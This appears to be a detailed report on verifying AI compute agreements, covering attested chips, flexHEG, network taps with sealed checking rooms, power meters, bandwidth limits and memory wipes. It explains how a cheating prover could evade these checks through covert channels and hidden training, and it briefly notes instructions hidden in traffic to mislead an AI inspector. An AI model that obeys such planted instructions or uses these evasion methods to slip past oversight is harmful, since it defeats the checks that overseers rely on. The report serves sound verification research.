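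A verifier could respond by putting guards, cameras or sealed enclosures around the servers. It would then have to trust these as well as the chip makers, and their cost would add to the 10–13%. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed statements from inside a data center controlled by a hostile state are unlikely to be enough on their own.

NVIDIA's "bare-metal" mode lets an AI lab run its own software directly on rented servers while keeping the servers' owner out. NVIDIA specifies that the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted". This suits a lab that is worried about the servers' owner, but it is a problem for a verifier that is worried about the lab, because the lab's software and administrators are inside the protected area.

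### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts a second processor next to the AI chip to deal with both the closed design of commercial chips and the prover's physical access. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It can also read part of the chip's internal state. Ideally, the guarantee processor's design would be open for anyone to inspect.

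A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the two processors and the AI chip's memory. If somebody tries to open it, the system erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. This would prevent misuse of a compromised chip, but a false alarm would destroy a chip worth perhaps $30,000.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that, besides signing a measurement at startup, the guarantee processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip may communicate with. A verifier could then check that the declared work is genuine and that the chips did nothing else. This would not detect chips that lack the processor.

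The aim is for the verifier to trust a processor whose design it can study, instead of the AI chip's own report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. The paper also suggests a certification process like the existing one for hardware that stores cryptographic keys. Even if the design is open, the factory might not follow it, so both parties would still need some way to check the finished chips.

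Splitting the manufacturing between two countries doesn't solve this either. The guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The prover has to worry about leaks if the verifier's country makes the processor, and the verifier has to worry about false reports if the prover's country makes it, even if the enclosure is perfect.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could probably take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could retrofit it to existing chips. They also listed flexHEG among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. Building the guarantees into new AI chips would take longer because of silicon lead times. Cankaya's cost target of 1–10% would allow $300–3,000 per $30,000 chip for a retrofit, including the processor, enclosure and installation. The parties would also have to agree on a design,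 a factory, a certifier and a way to supervise installation.

Researchers have since continued to work on several of the parts. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Quintus Kilbourn of the research company Flashbots discussed ways to develop open-source hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods that use the physical properties of AI hardware to detect tampering and are meant to withstand attacks by states. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued that cheaper formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design or program meets its specification, could remove many vulnerabilities. This work could help flexHEG, which is still far from having millions of devices installed.

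### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Supporters of attestation have a good case on cost. The hardware is already in many data centers, inference runs only a few percent slower when the software is set up well, and the verifier doesn't need to see the model. Commercial demand also means governments wouldn't have to pay for all the development. Labs want to protect their weights from theft, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing will help expand the private cloud service behind Apple's AI features. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about improved chips in the long run.

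Cankaya objects that in a dispute between states, probably no one would trust a commercial chipmaker to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from its own. Neither NVIDIA nor Intel could prove to a Chinese official that it had never given a signing key to an American agency.

An open design would answer part of this objection, but Cankaya doubts that two rivals could ever confirm that a complex chip is free of sabotage. He notes that three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections produced only very simple chips, and he cites a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. He adds that even making a processor secure enough for one country's own security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure.

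The nuclear precedent is strong evidence against using flexHEG as a basis for an early agreement, though it doesn't prove that the task is impossible. A general-purpose processor that reads all of an AI chip's traffic is much more complex than the chips those researchers succeeded with. Advances in formal verification could make its design more trustworthy, but they wouldn't reveal a change made in the factory. Cankaya would rather have each country check the work on processors it made itself, which avoids the need for a shared chip.

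The dispute matters much less for a company audit. An American lab and its auditor probably already rely on Intel and NVIDIA, and a lab that broke into its own chips would risk prosecution or ruin if an employee reported it. The servers may also belong to a cloud provider with no reason to help the lab cheat. In such an audit, attestation is among the best methods available for verifying inference on one server, because it costs far less than a proof and doesn't require the auditor to have a copy of the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. This would let an auditor confirm that users are getting the model that passed its safety tests.

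Attestation is much less trustworthy for verifying a treaty, because the prover's government may control the building, have skilled engineers, and gain enough from cheating to justify spending years on breaking a chip. Scher and Thiergart see trusted execution environments as a way for two countries to test each other's models without exposing secrets, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Attested chips could still make cheating harder if the prover also had to get past other checks. Cankaya's design allows signing keys and tamper seals as additional defenses, but doesn't rely on them alone.

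## Network taps and sealed checking rooms

A verifier that doesn't trust the prover's chips can monitor the cables instead. In a design from Cankaya's June 2026 working draft, simple devices hash all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and computers belonging to each side repeat the work that produced the hashed traffic, in a sealed room inside the prover's data center. Only hashes and short verdicts leave the building. The design doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, but it does require a lot of physical security, and nobody has built it yet.

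### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot a question, and a server in a monitored data center answers it.

1. The question arrives over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves over the same one, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' requests. An optical splitter sends a copy of everything to the tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It runs no software and makes no attempt to find where one message ends and the next begins. It also adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Each side records the time when it receives the hash.
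3. The hashes leave over an optical fiber. On the way, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, which removes anything hidden in the color or timing of the original. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, so the verifier can tell if the prover changed a hash.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which might say that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 contain the answer to this question.
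5. Months later, the verifier picks hash 5,017. Its request enters the sealed room over a one-way link with only a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry and whatever the room needs to repeat the computation, including the model.
6. Each side's computer checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the model again.
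7. The computers then check whether the work was allowed. For example, the model may have to be on an approved list, and the answer must not help with a banned use.
8. If the computers agree, the verdict leaves over another monitored fiber, and both sides receive a copy. Normally it says little more than which hashes passed.

The prover keeps the old traffic, so the verifier can check it again later with better software. A cheater therefore has to guess what future software will catch.

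Step 7 can require judgment. A computer can easily look up a model on a list, but deciding whether a conversation helped with fraud is harder. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors and cites one system in which the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A prover could try to mislead an AI inspector with instructions hidden in the traffic.

### Replacing the shared chip

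In Cankaya's design, the verifier trusts its own tap, and the prover trusts its own computer to check what the tap sends. If they shared a single device instead, both sides would have to trust the same chip.

The sealed room applies the same idea to more complicated work. It holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. A false "pass" would require the verifier's own cluster to produce a wrong result. The verifier's cluster could leak data through the verdict only if the comparison with the prover's cluster failed to catch the message.

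The splitters, one-way links and enclosures are the only parts that both sides must trust. They contain no logic that could be secretly reprogrammed, and either side can remove one and examine it in a laboratory.

However, a small computer that one country can secure is too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya therefore has the small computer pass the inputs to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip. The small computer withholds the output the prover claimed and compares it with the chip's output itself, so a sabotaged chip can't simply return the expected answer. A prover could still try to hide the expected answer in the inputs.

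Requiring agreement also lets any one cluster block a verdict by disagreeing. A prover who expects to fail a check could program its cluster to produce a different result, leaving the verifier with a dispute instead of evidence of a violation. The third party's result could help settle the dispute, but the draft doesn't say how.

### What both sides still have to trust

The list is long, and most of it concerns the building:

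- Every cable out of the monitored group must pass through a tap. One forgotten fiber would defeat the whole system.
- The servers must not be able to send much by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya proposes enclosures, jamming and electrical filters. Filters for secret government rooms already exist, but manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand, in small numbers.
- Guards and sensors must track who enters and which devices they touch. The verifier could also recruit a guard to steal secrets, so the prover may want teams of people with different backgrounds who watch each other.
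- Somebody must install the taps and the room's computers correctly and supply them with power. Cankaya leaves secure installation for later work.
- Each side must be able to make, or at least obtain, small computers that it trusts itself.
- Re-running a computation must reproduce the original output, which requires the prover to log details such as how many requests a server handled at once.

Cankaya thinks keeping hidden signals below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a prover would need about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, but less than half a minute to send a page of text. The limit therefore protects against large secret transfers but not against leaks of small, valuable results.

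The sealed room has to meet a stricter standard, since even a few leaked bits could matter. It may be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center. But if every monitored site has its own room, each room is another place where secrets could leak.

### How far the tap has got

Cankaya and four coauthors describe the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit where the data center connects to the outside world. They have not built it, and their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link.

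The estimate for real hardware is more encouraging. Suppose 100,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens per second, and the service wraps every token in a 200-byte message:

$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 200\ \text{bytes} = 40\ \text{GB per second}$$

That is 320 gigabits per second. A reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using about 13% of its circuits. That price covers only the chip, but according to the paper, the parts for a demonstration should cost less than the time of the engineers, perhaps a small team working for a few months. Similar equipment is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange used 60 such devices to record and timestamp its trading traffic.

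The prover would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The paper estimates that the hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data center. The estimate is deliberately high because most of each 200-byte message is standard wrapping that the prover could reconstruct instead of storing.

The contents of a very small piece of traffic could be guessed from its hash, since a single token in a predictable wrapper has only about 200,000 possible values. The paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

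The device also has to stop the data center from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets contain fields that the sender can fill in almost freely, such as port numbers, so the device overwrites them with random values. To generate these values, the prover and verifier each commit to a number, reveal it, and combine the two, so neither can choose the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

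For common internet connections, the device has to do more than hash traffic. It must also remember the state of each connection and adjust numbers in every packet. Researchers have built a similar device from a reprogrammed network switch, but Cankaya says nobody has yet built one with the logic wired permanently into its circuits, which would be easier to secure.

Even with clean packets, the prover can hide data in its choice between nearly tied tokens, unless re-runs are exact. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs could prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

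The paper leaves re-running, physical security and the rules to others, and it doesn't limit hidden messages coming in. A tap at the edge of the data center can't stop a secret job from running inside. It can only make the results harder to get out, and a secret job might need to send out very little.

Taps closer to the chips would reveal more. Baker and colleagues think tapping individual chips would be very difficult, because the device would have to intercept the chips' connections to memory or to each other. Tapping whole servers or racks is easier but shows less of the work.

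### A neutral data center

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a related scheme with two jointly inspected data centers. The prover does its normal work in the first, which produces hashes of the models, data and code. The prover later sends the encrypted records to the second, which is in neutral territory. Computers there check the records against the hashes, run the verifier's tests, output the results and delete the data.

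| | Cankaya | Neutral data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the hashes | Network taps | Attested chips, network devices or both |
| Place of the check | A sealed room at each monitored site | One or a few shared sites |
| Prover's secrets | Stay in the building | Leave in encrypted form |
| Computers that do the check | Each side's own, compared with each other | Jointly inspected, using confidential computing |

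A shared site needs only one set of guards and could have more computing power than a small room. It may also help the verifier keep its tests secret. In Cankaya's design, the prover can monitor what the verifier sends into the room and might learn what the tests check for.

However, the prover has to let its most valuable data leave the country, protected by encryption and by computers it doesn't control alone. The Oxford report itself notes that no civilian AI data center is currently thought able to withstand a determined attack by a capable state. Using confidential computing for the checks also brings back the problem of trusting a commercial chip maker.

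The two designs could be combined. The Oxford report suggests that if no network device is acceptable to both sides, two or three independently made devices could hash the same traffic and raise an alarm if the hashes differ. Cankaya considers shared checking rooms an option if the parties can agree on a safe way to transfer the data.

The Oxford report predicts that states could verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. It says network devices might take as little as several months to design and install, but that many questions about their difficulty, cost and timing remain open. These estimates seem optimistic for a system that also needs a secure neutral site.

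### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't show why it failed. The prover may have run a forbidden model, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A cheater can pass off violations as faults if the verifier excuses every mismatch, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

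False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of checks grows, and Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of items a day. If one honestly reported computation in a million fails to reproduce, a million daily checks would produce about one false alarm a day. Each could lead to accusations between governments.

The parties could agree to ignore mismatches up to that rate, but a large fleet handles so much work that even a tiny allowance leaves room to cheat. In Cankaya's example of a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, one in a million is 17,000 requests. A prover that falsified that many would only double the usual number of failures, and the verifier might need several days of results to confirm the increase.

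Some failures are easier to interpret than others. If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright, because it was responsible for keeping the traffic. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be false information from the prover or a technical fault. If the checking room's computers give different answers from each other, one of them may be broken or sabotaged.

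Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms first, and then agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until they can attribute a failure to error or malice. The room might first release the hashes of the suspicious data. A third party's computer could then examine the disputed item, or a team of inspectors could visit. The Oxford report similarly raises the option of leaving routine checks to software and having people judge only the ambiguous results.

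It also describes a way to put pressure on the prover. Hardware would encrypt a newly trained model with keys from both sides, so the prover couldn't use it until the verifier released its key. If the checks gave inconsistent results, the verifier could hold its key back. This would give the prover a strong reason to resolve the problem quickly, but a false alarm could lock an honest company out of a model that was very expensive to train. A hostile verifier could cause the same delay on purpose.

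None of this is a usable procedure. Cankaya leaves "investigation" out of the draft, calling it a partly political question, and says the section on threats is underdeveloped. The parties would still have to decide who may order the next stage, how long the prover has to respond, and what happens if the final stage is inconclusive. They would also be asking the prover to reveal more of its secrets just when relations were at their worst.

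### Proving that the checking software works

The computers in the sealed room have to open files that the prover supplies. If the code that reads them has a bug, a cheating prover could construct a file that takes over the computer and makes it report a pass. Cankaya therefore distrusts any software that the relying side didn't write, unless that side can formally verify it.

A formal proof is useful between rivals because each side can check it on its own computer, no matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper. An AI model may write many wrong proofs before it finds a correct one, but a small program called a proof checker rejects the wrong ones. The two sides then have to trust the checker and agree on the specification, which states what the software should do.

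Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, demonstrated large-scale program verification in October 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, where a program passes data to a library, would not cause crashes under stated conditions. A separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed the proofs. They apply to the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

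Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including one in a popular program for reading XML files and an image decoder bug that appeared only with about 64 MB of input. A checking room would need similar code to open the prover's files, and an attacker would look for bugs like these.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of Linux. They also establish only the stated properties. A program that never crashes can still give the wrong verdict, so the checking software would also need a specification of a correct verdict. Writing one is feasible for software that compares two hashes, but nobody knows how to write one for an AI inspector that decides whether a conversation helped with fraud.

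A proof also doesn't cover the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Such a flaw would be especially serious if all the computers in the room ran the same verified program on the same runtime, since they could all fail at once. The parties would have to weigh the benefits of sharing one well-proved program against those of writing several different ones.

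Zero-knowledge proofs that require less computation could remove the need for the room, which is Cankaya's "plan B". In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. That is about 72 times slower per GPU than running the model normally.

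At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 930,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day. Cankaya estimated 11,000 a day, based on an older system and a smaller model. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so about 225 threads could keep up with the 100 GPUs.

FlashProve includes a slow verifier written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem, and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Both gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean proofs and the running code describe the same system, and somebody still has to compare them by hand. FlashProve's proofs would also have to match the traffic that the taps hashed before they could replace the sealed room. Cankaya considers it an open problem to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

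### Would it work for training?

Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference. A group of a few hundred chips can run a model on its own, so the heaviest traffic stays inside the group and the tap handles little more than text and files. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates across the whole cluster, so the monitored group may have to include all of it. Repeating even a short part of the training run could take more computing power than a small checking room has.

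The design might extend to training if the developer splits the run into loosely connected groups of machines. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains on its own share of the data for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. The checking room could take one group's starting weights and data, repeat its work up to the next exchange, and compare the result with the traffic that the tap hashed. With 100 equal groups, each check would repeat the work of 1% of the machines. This is still speculative and would require exactly repeatable training.

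The same method could make cheating easier elsewhere. If loosely connected groups can train a large model, a prover can spread a secret run over many small data centers. The Oxford report assumes that such training will become practical with little loss of efficiency and concludes that verifiers would have to monitor small sites as well as large ones.

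## Power meters, bandwidth limits and memory wipes

Network taps and sealed rooms still depend on someone re-running the prover's work. A verifier can instead measure how much electricity a data center uses, limit how much data its machines exchange, or have the prover periodically erase the machines' memory. None of these methods requires a copy of the model or its data. The evidence is indirect, though. It can show that there was little room for a hidden training run, but it reveals almost nothing about how a declared run was carried out.

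### Why energy doesn't give the number of operations

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might seem a good way to count operations. Over any period,

$$E = rC + E_0$$

where $E$ is the energy the meter records, $C$ the number of operations, $r$ the average energy per operation, and $E_0$ the energy that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The verifier wants to know $C$, but the meter gives only $E$. A chip that spends 1,000 joules on computing could have done $10^{15}$ operations at one picojoule each (a trillionth of a joule), or half as many at two picojoules.

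The value of $r$ depends on choices the prover makes. Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers. The numbers themselves matter too, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. The chip's voltage and the distance the data travels also affect $r$.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how the energy used per operation varies on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-center chip. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of almost two, and the location of the data changed it by only 4%. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock, so they used general chip physics to estimate that voltage changes the energy by a factor of about 1.5.

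### How much hidden work a power meter can't exclude

To see what a power meter could contribute, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the meter works perfectly and that other methods have already confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format. These assumptions narrow the energy use of the declared work to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier still doesn't know where in this range the true figure lies, so it can object only if the total energy exceeds the most that an honest run could have used.

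The energy that this uncertainty leaves unexplained sets one limit on hidden work. The time that the declared work leaves free on the chip sets another. If $h$ is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, the hidden work that the verifier can't exclude is at most

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51}\,h + 0.26,\;\; 2(1-h)\right]$$

The 0.51 is the lowest measured energy of a hidden operation, in picojoules, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The 2 accounts for the chip doing 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The result is a multiple of the declared capacity, which is the number of 16-bit operations the chip could do in the whole period.

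The two limits meet at $h = 0.42$, where both are about 1.16. In this worst case, a verifier with only the meter and the confirmed declaration can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of the declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations may use the faster format.

The 1.16 is an upper bound that perhaps no real program could reach. It assumes that the declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible while idle power is also at its lowest. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, with undeclared work in only one job of each pair. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the declared capacity, and someone reading the meter could not have told the two jobs apart. The true worst case for this chip, under the conditions they tested, is between 0.41 and 1.16.

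More information brings the upper bound down:

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the last | Hidden work it can't exclude |
| --- | --- |
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as one language-model layer did in the cheaper of two tested configurations | 0.071 |
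| That the chip was in use throughout, so its idle power can't have been that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The last figure is 5.9% of the declared capacity, about a twentieth of the original bound, but it depends on several conditions that a verifier can't yet meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the prover used. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 100%. Chips could attest to their clock speed, operators could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it, but Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods can be deployed yet.

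The 0.34 bound also holds only if the verifier's hardware uses nearly the same energy per operation as the prover's. Three other A100s were within 2–3% of the first. With chips from different manufacturers, the bound might be about 0.54.

The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. The layer came from Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, and processed real text in two configurations. The lower-energy configuration used about five times as much energy per operation as the lowest-energy hidden work in the earlier test, which multiplied zeros and so computed nothing useful. It seems reasonable to expect hidden training to use more energy per operation than multiplying zeros, but a single layer from one model can't establish a minimum for all useful work. If the verifier instead assumes only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format,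 which is likely for training, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

In Shavit's example of 100,000 chips, even 5.9% would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, far more than the about 314 needed for the forbidden run of $10^{25}$ operations. This comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues have no version of their bound for a whole data center, where the prover can divide the declared work among many chips.

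A chip that draws no power does no computing, so a meter could give strong evidence that a machine is switched off. It is harder to verify that a machine is on but idle. The A100's idle power ranged from 63 to 96 watts, and the formula gives a bound of 0.26 even when the prover declares no work.

### Readings from the chips themselves

AI chips already report their own power use, clock speed, memory traffic and utilization. This telemetry would fill some of the gaps that an outside meter leaves, but it comes from hardware and software that the prover controls. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could rely on it only with tamper-resistant ways to read it and attested monitoring software, neither of which exists yet.

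The main attraction of an outside meter is that it avoids this problem. The A100 study used the chip's built-in energy counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A meter on the power cable would also register the energy lost in cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty about $E_0$ and probably make the bounds weaker in practice.

The study is about how much computing took place. Software can also use telemetry to work out what kind it was, for example training or inference. It can do this fairly well when operators cooperate, but Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari in which the software was less accurate on disguised work.

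Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the prover's code. The inspectors would record power, network traffic and other measurements while they know exactly which job is running, and software would later check whether the measurements still match. Scher and Thiergart were optimistic that this could work within two years, perhaps even against capable states. Each new kind of job would require another visit. The inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, so the two suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time with restricted communication to their home country.

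More detailed measurements also reveal more about the model. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions. An antenna that let the verifier measure clock speed might therefore also reveal something about the model, while a meter that reported only total monthly energy use would reveal very little.

### Why training needs faster connections than inference

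In a large training run, groups of chips normally combine their updates after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. An update contains a number for every weight, so each group has to send and receive roughly as much data as the model takes up. In inference, a group that holds the whole model only needs to receive a question and send back an answer.

Scher and Thiergart estimated the difference for Llama 3.1, the model with 405 billion weights, on groups of 128 H100 chips. In training, each group would send about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second, and receive the same amount. The text for inference would take about 85 kilobytes per second, some 1.5 million times less. (The inference figure is rough, since it scales up a test on 16 chips.)

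A verifier could exploit this difference by limiting the connections between groups. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each update takes one byte per weight, and the limit is 10 MB per second. Sending one update then takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{7}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 100{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}$$

At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 30 years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the limit is still over 100 times higher than what Llama 3.1 needs for text.

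In this design, the chips within a group keep their fast connections, while network equipment slows the connections between groups. The equipment has a physical switch between fast and slow, which inspectors can check on visits and watch through cameras. Inspectors don't need to see the prover's weights, code or data, but they must make sure the groups have no other way to communicate, which may mean putting each group in an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

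The switch is necessary because the limit would also slow down loading models. Loading the trillion-weight model would take another 28 hours, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast connections briefly, for example once every 48 hours. The verifier would need some other assurance about what data moves while the connections are fast.

They expect little cost for text inference and judged in 2024 that the equipment would take less than two years to develop. Services that produce images or video might need much higher limits or separate supervision. The equipment is easy to replace, so the parties can adjust the limit as technology changes. However, a government that abandons the agreement can also quickly restore the fast connections.

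### How low-communication training weakens the limit

The 28-hour calculation assumes that the groups exchange a full update after every step. In low-communication training, such as the DiLoCo method, they exchange updates less often and can also compress them. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction in traffic from each technique, or 10,000-fold in total. Llama 3.1 would then need about 13 MB per second for each group, so a limit of 10 MB per second would hardly slow its training.

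They therefore suggested a much stricter limit of one megabit (0.125 MB) per second. This would slow such training about a hundredfold and still leave enough capacity for text. They also considered dividing the model's layers among the groups, which normally requires less communication than exchanging updates. Even with a generous allowance for compression, their example ran about 2,000 times slower than Llama's original training. They called the limit illustrative because both training and inference will change.

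Low-communication training has improved since then, though the best evidence is still for models well below the frontier. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, compared it with standard training on models with up to 9 billion weights. With eight groups, low-communication training performed about as well and needed roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The gap in quality also tended to shrink as the models grew, which weakens the hope that the method will fail at larger scales.

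*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2–5 gigabits (250–625 MB) per second. That is far above the limits in these examples but ordinary capacity between data centers.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model over slower internet connections. It had 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, each with at least eight B200 chips. To test communication speed, they capped each participant's connection at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The upload cap is about 14 MB per second, close to the 10 MB in the example above. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

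The finished model did about as well as Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained in the usual way, on several tests and somewhat worse on others. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fully controlled, since the models differed in data and training methods. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024. Training it took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations (using the usual estimate of six per weight per token), a twentieth of the forbidden run in Shavit's example.

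The largest reported model has 107 billion weights. Import AI (2025) quotes the developers of DiLoCoX, another system based on DiLoCo, as saying that it can train a model of this size over connections of one gigabit per second.

These results don't show what would happen with many more groups. A data center with 100,000 chips in groups of 128 would have about 780 groups, while Covenant-72B combined updates from at most 20 participants. Each group would also have to hold or share a much larger model. A verifier therefore can't safely assume either that the published savings would apply to a frontier run or that they wouldn't.

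Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale. Epoch AI found that such training was growing about 20-fold a year, but thought the independent developers behind it were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. This gives a verifier little reassurance when the prover is a state or a large AI company, which already has the chips.

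A bandwidth limit can show that ordinary training between groups would be very slow, but not that no training took place. The strength of the evidence depends on research that the verifier doesn't control. The limit also does little to slow the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates practice answers, because that part is inference.

### Proof of secure erasure

A training run can continue only if its accumulated weight changes stay in memory. If the prover periodically erases a machine and reloads an approved model, any other training progress on that machine is lost. Restoring it would require sending all the accumulated changes back over the limited connection, which could be much more data than one compressed update. Low-communication training makes bandwidth limits less effective, and memory wipes could make up for part of that loss.

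The verifier needs evidence that the prover really erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to get it without trusting the prover's hardware, called proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends a short random number.
2. The prover uses it to calculate a very long series of hashes and fills the memory with them. Each hash depends on earlier ones, so there is no quick way to calculate one on its own.
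3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, and the prover has to answer within a very short time.
4. The verifier compares the answers with hashes that it calculated itself. It needs only the ones it asks about.

If other data still occupied one of those locations, the prover would have to recalculate the missing hash before time ran out. In Amodo Design's setup, that takes at least 65,536 hash calculations, and the server's main processor can do only about 41,000 within the one-millisecond limit.

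Under the usual sampling rule, about 450 correct answers are enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that 100 GB or more of a 15 TB system's storage held something else. The prover also has to fill all the memory at the same time, because wiping one device doesn't show what is stored on another.

Most of the work goes into hashes that the prover calculates and then discards, since only those that are hard to recalculate can stay in memory. In one configuration, the prover had to calculate about 2,000 hashes for each one it kept, and filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller parts made this much faster. (Amodo Design's first published results left out part of the security requirement. The times here are the corrected ones.)

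### How long a wipe takes

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory, along with an attached solid-state drive. The firm then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200 chips. From these, it estimated that erasing the working memory of the processors and AI chips in one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes.

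Erasing the drives as well could take more than 24 hours. The test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second. Filling one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system may have 15 terabytes. Writing to several drives at once might help, as might using data centers that keep the drives away from the AI chips.

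Both GB200 times are projected, not measured, and Amodo Design has yet to calculate how long the questions and answers would take. A 43-minute wipe every day would put the machines out of use for 3% of the time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would raise that to 14%. Reloading the model would add to both figures.

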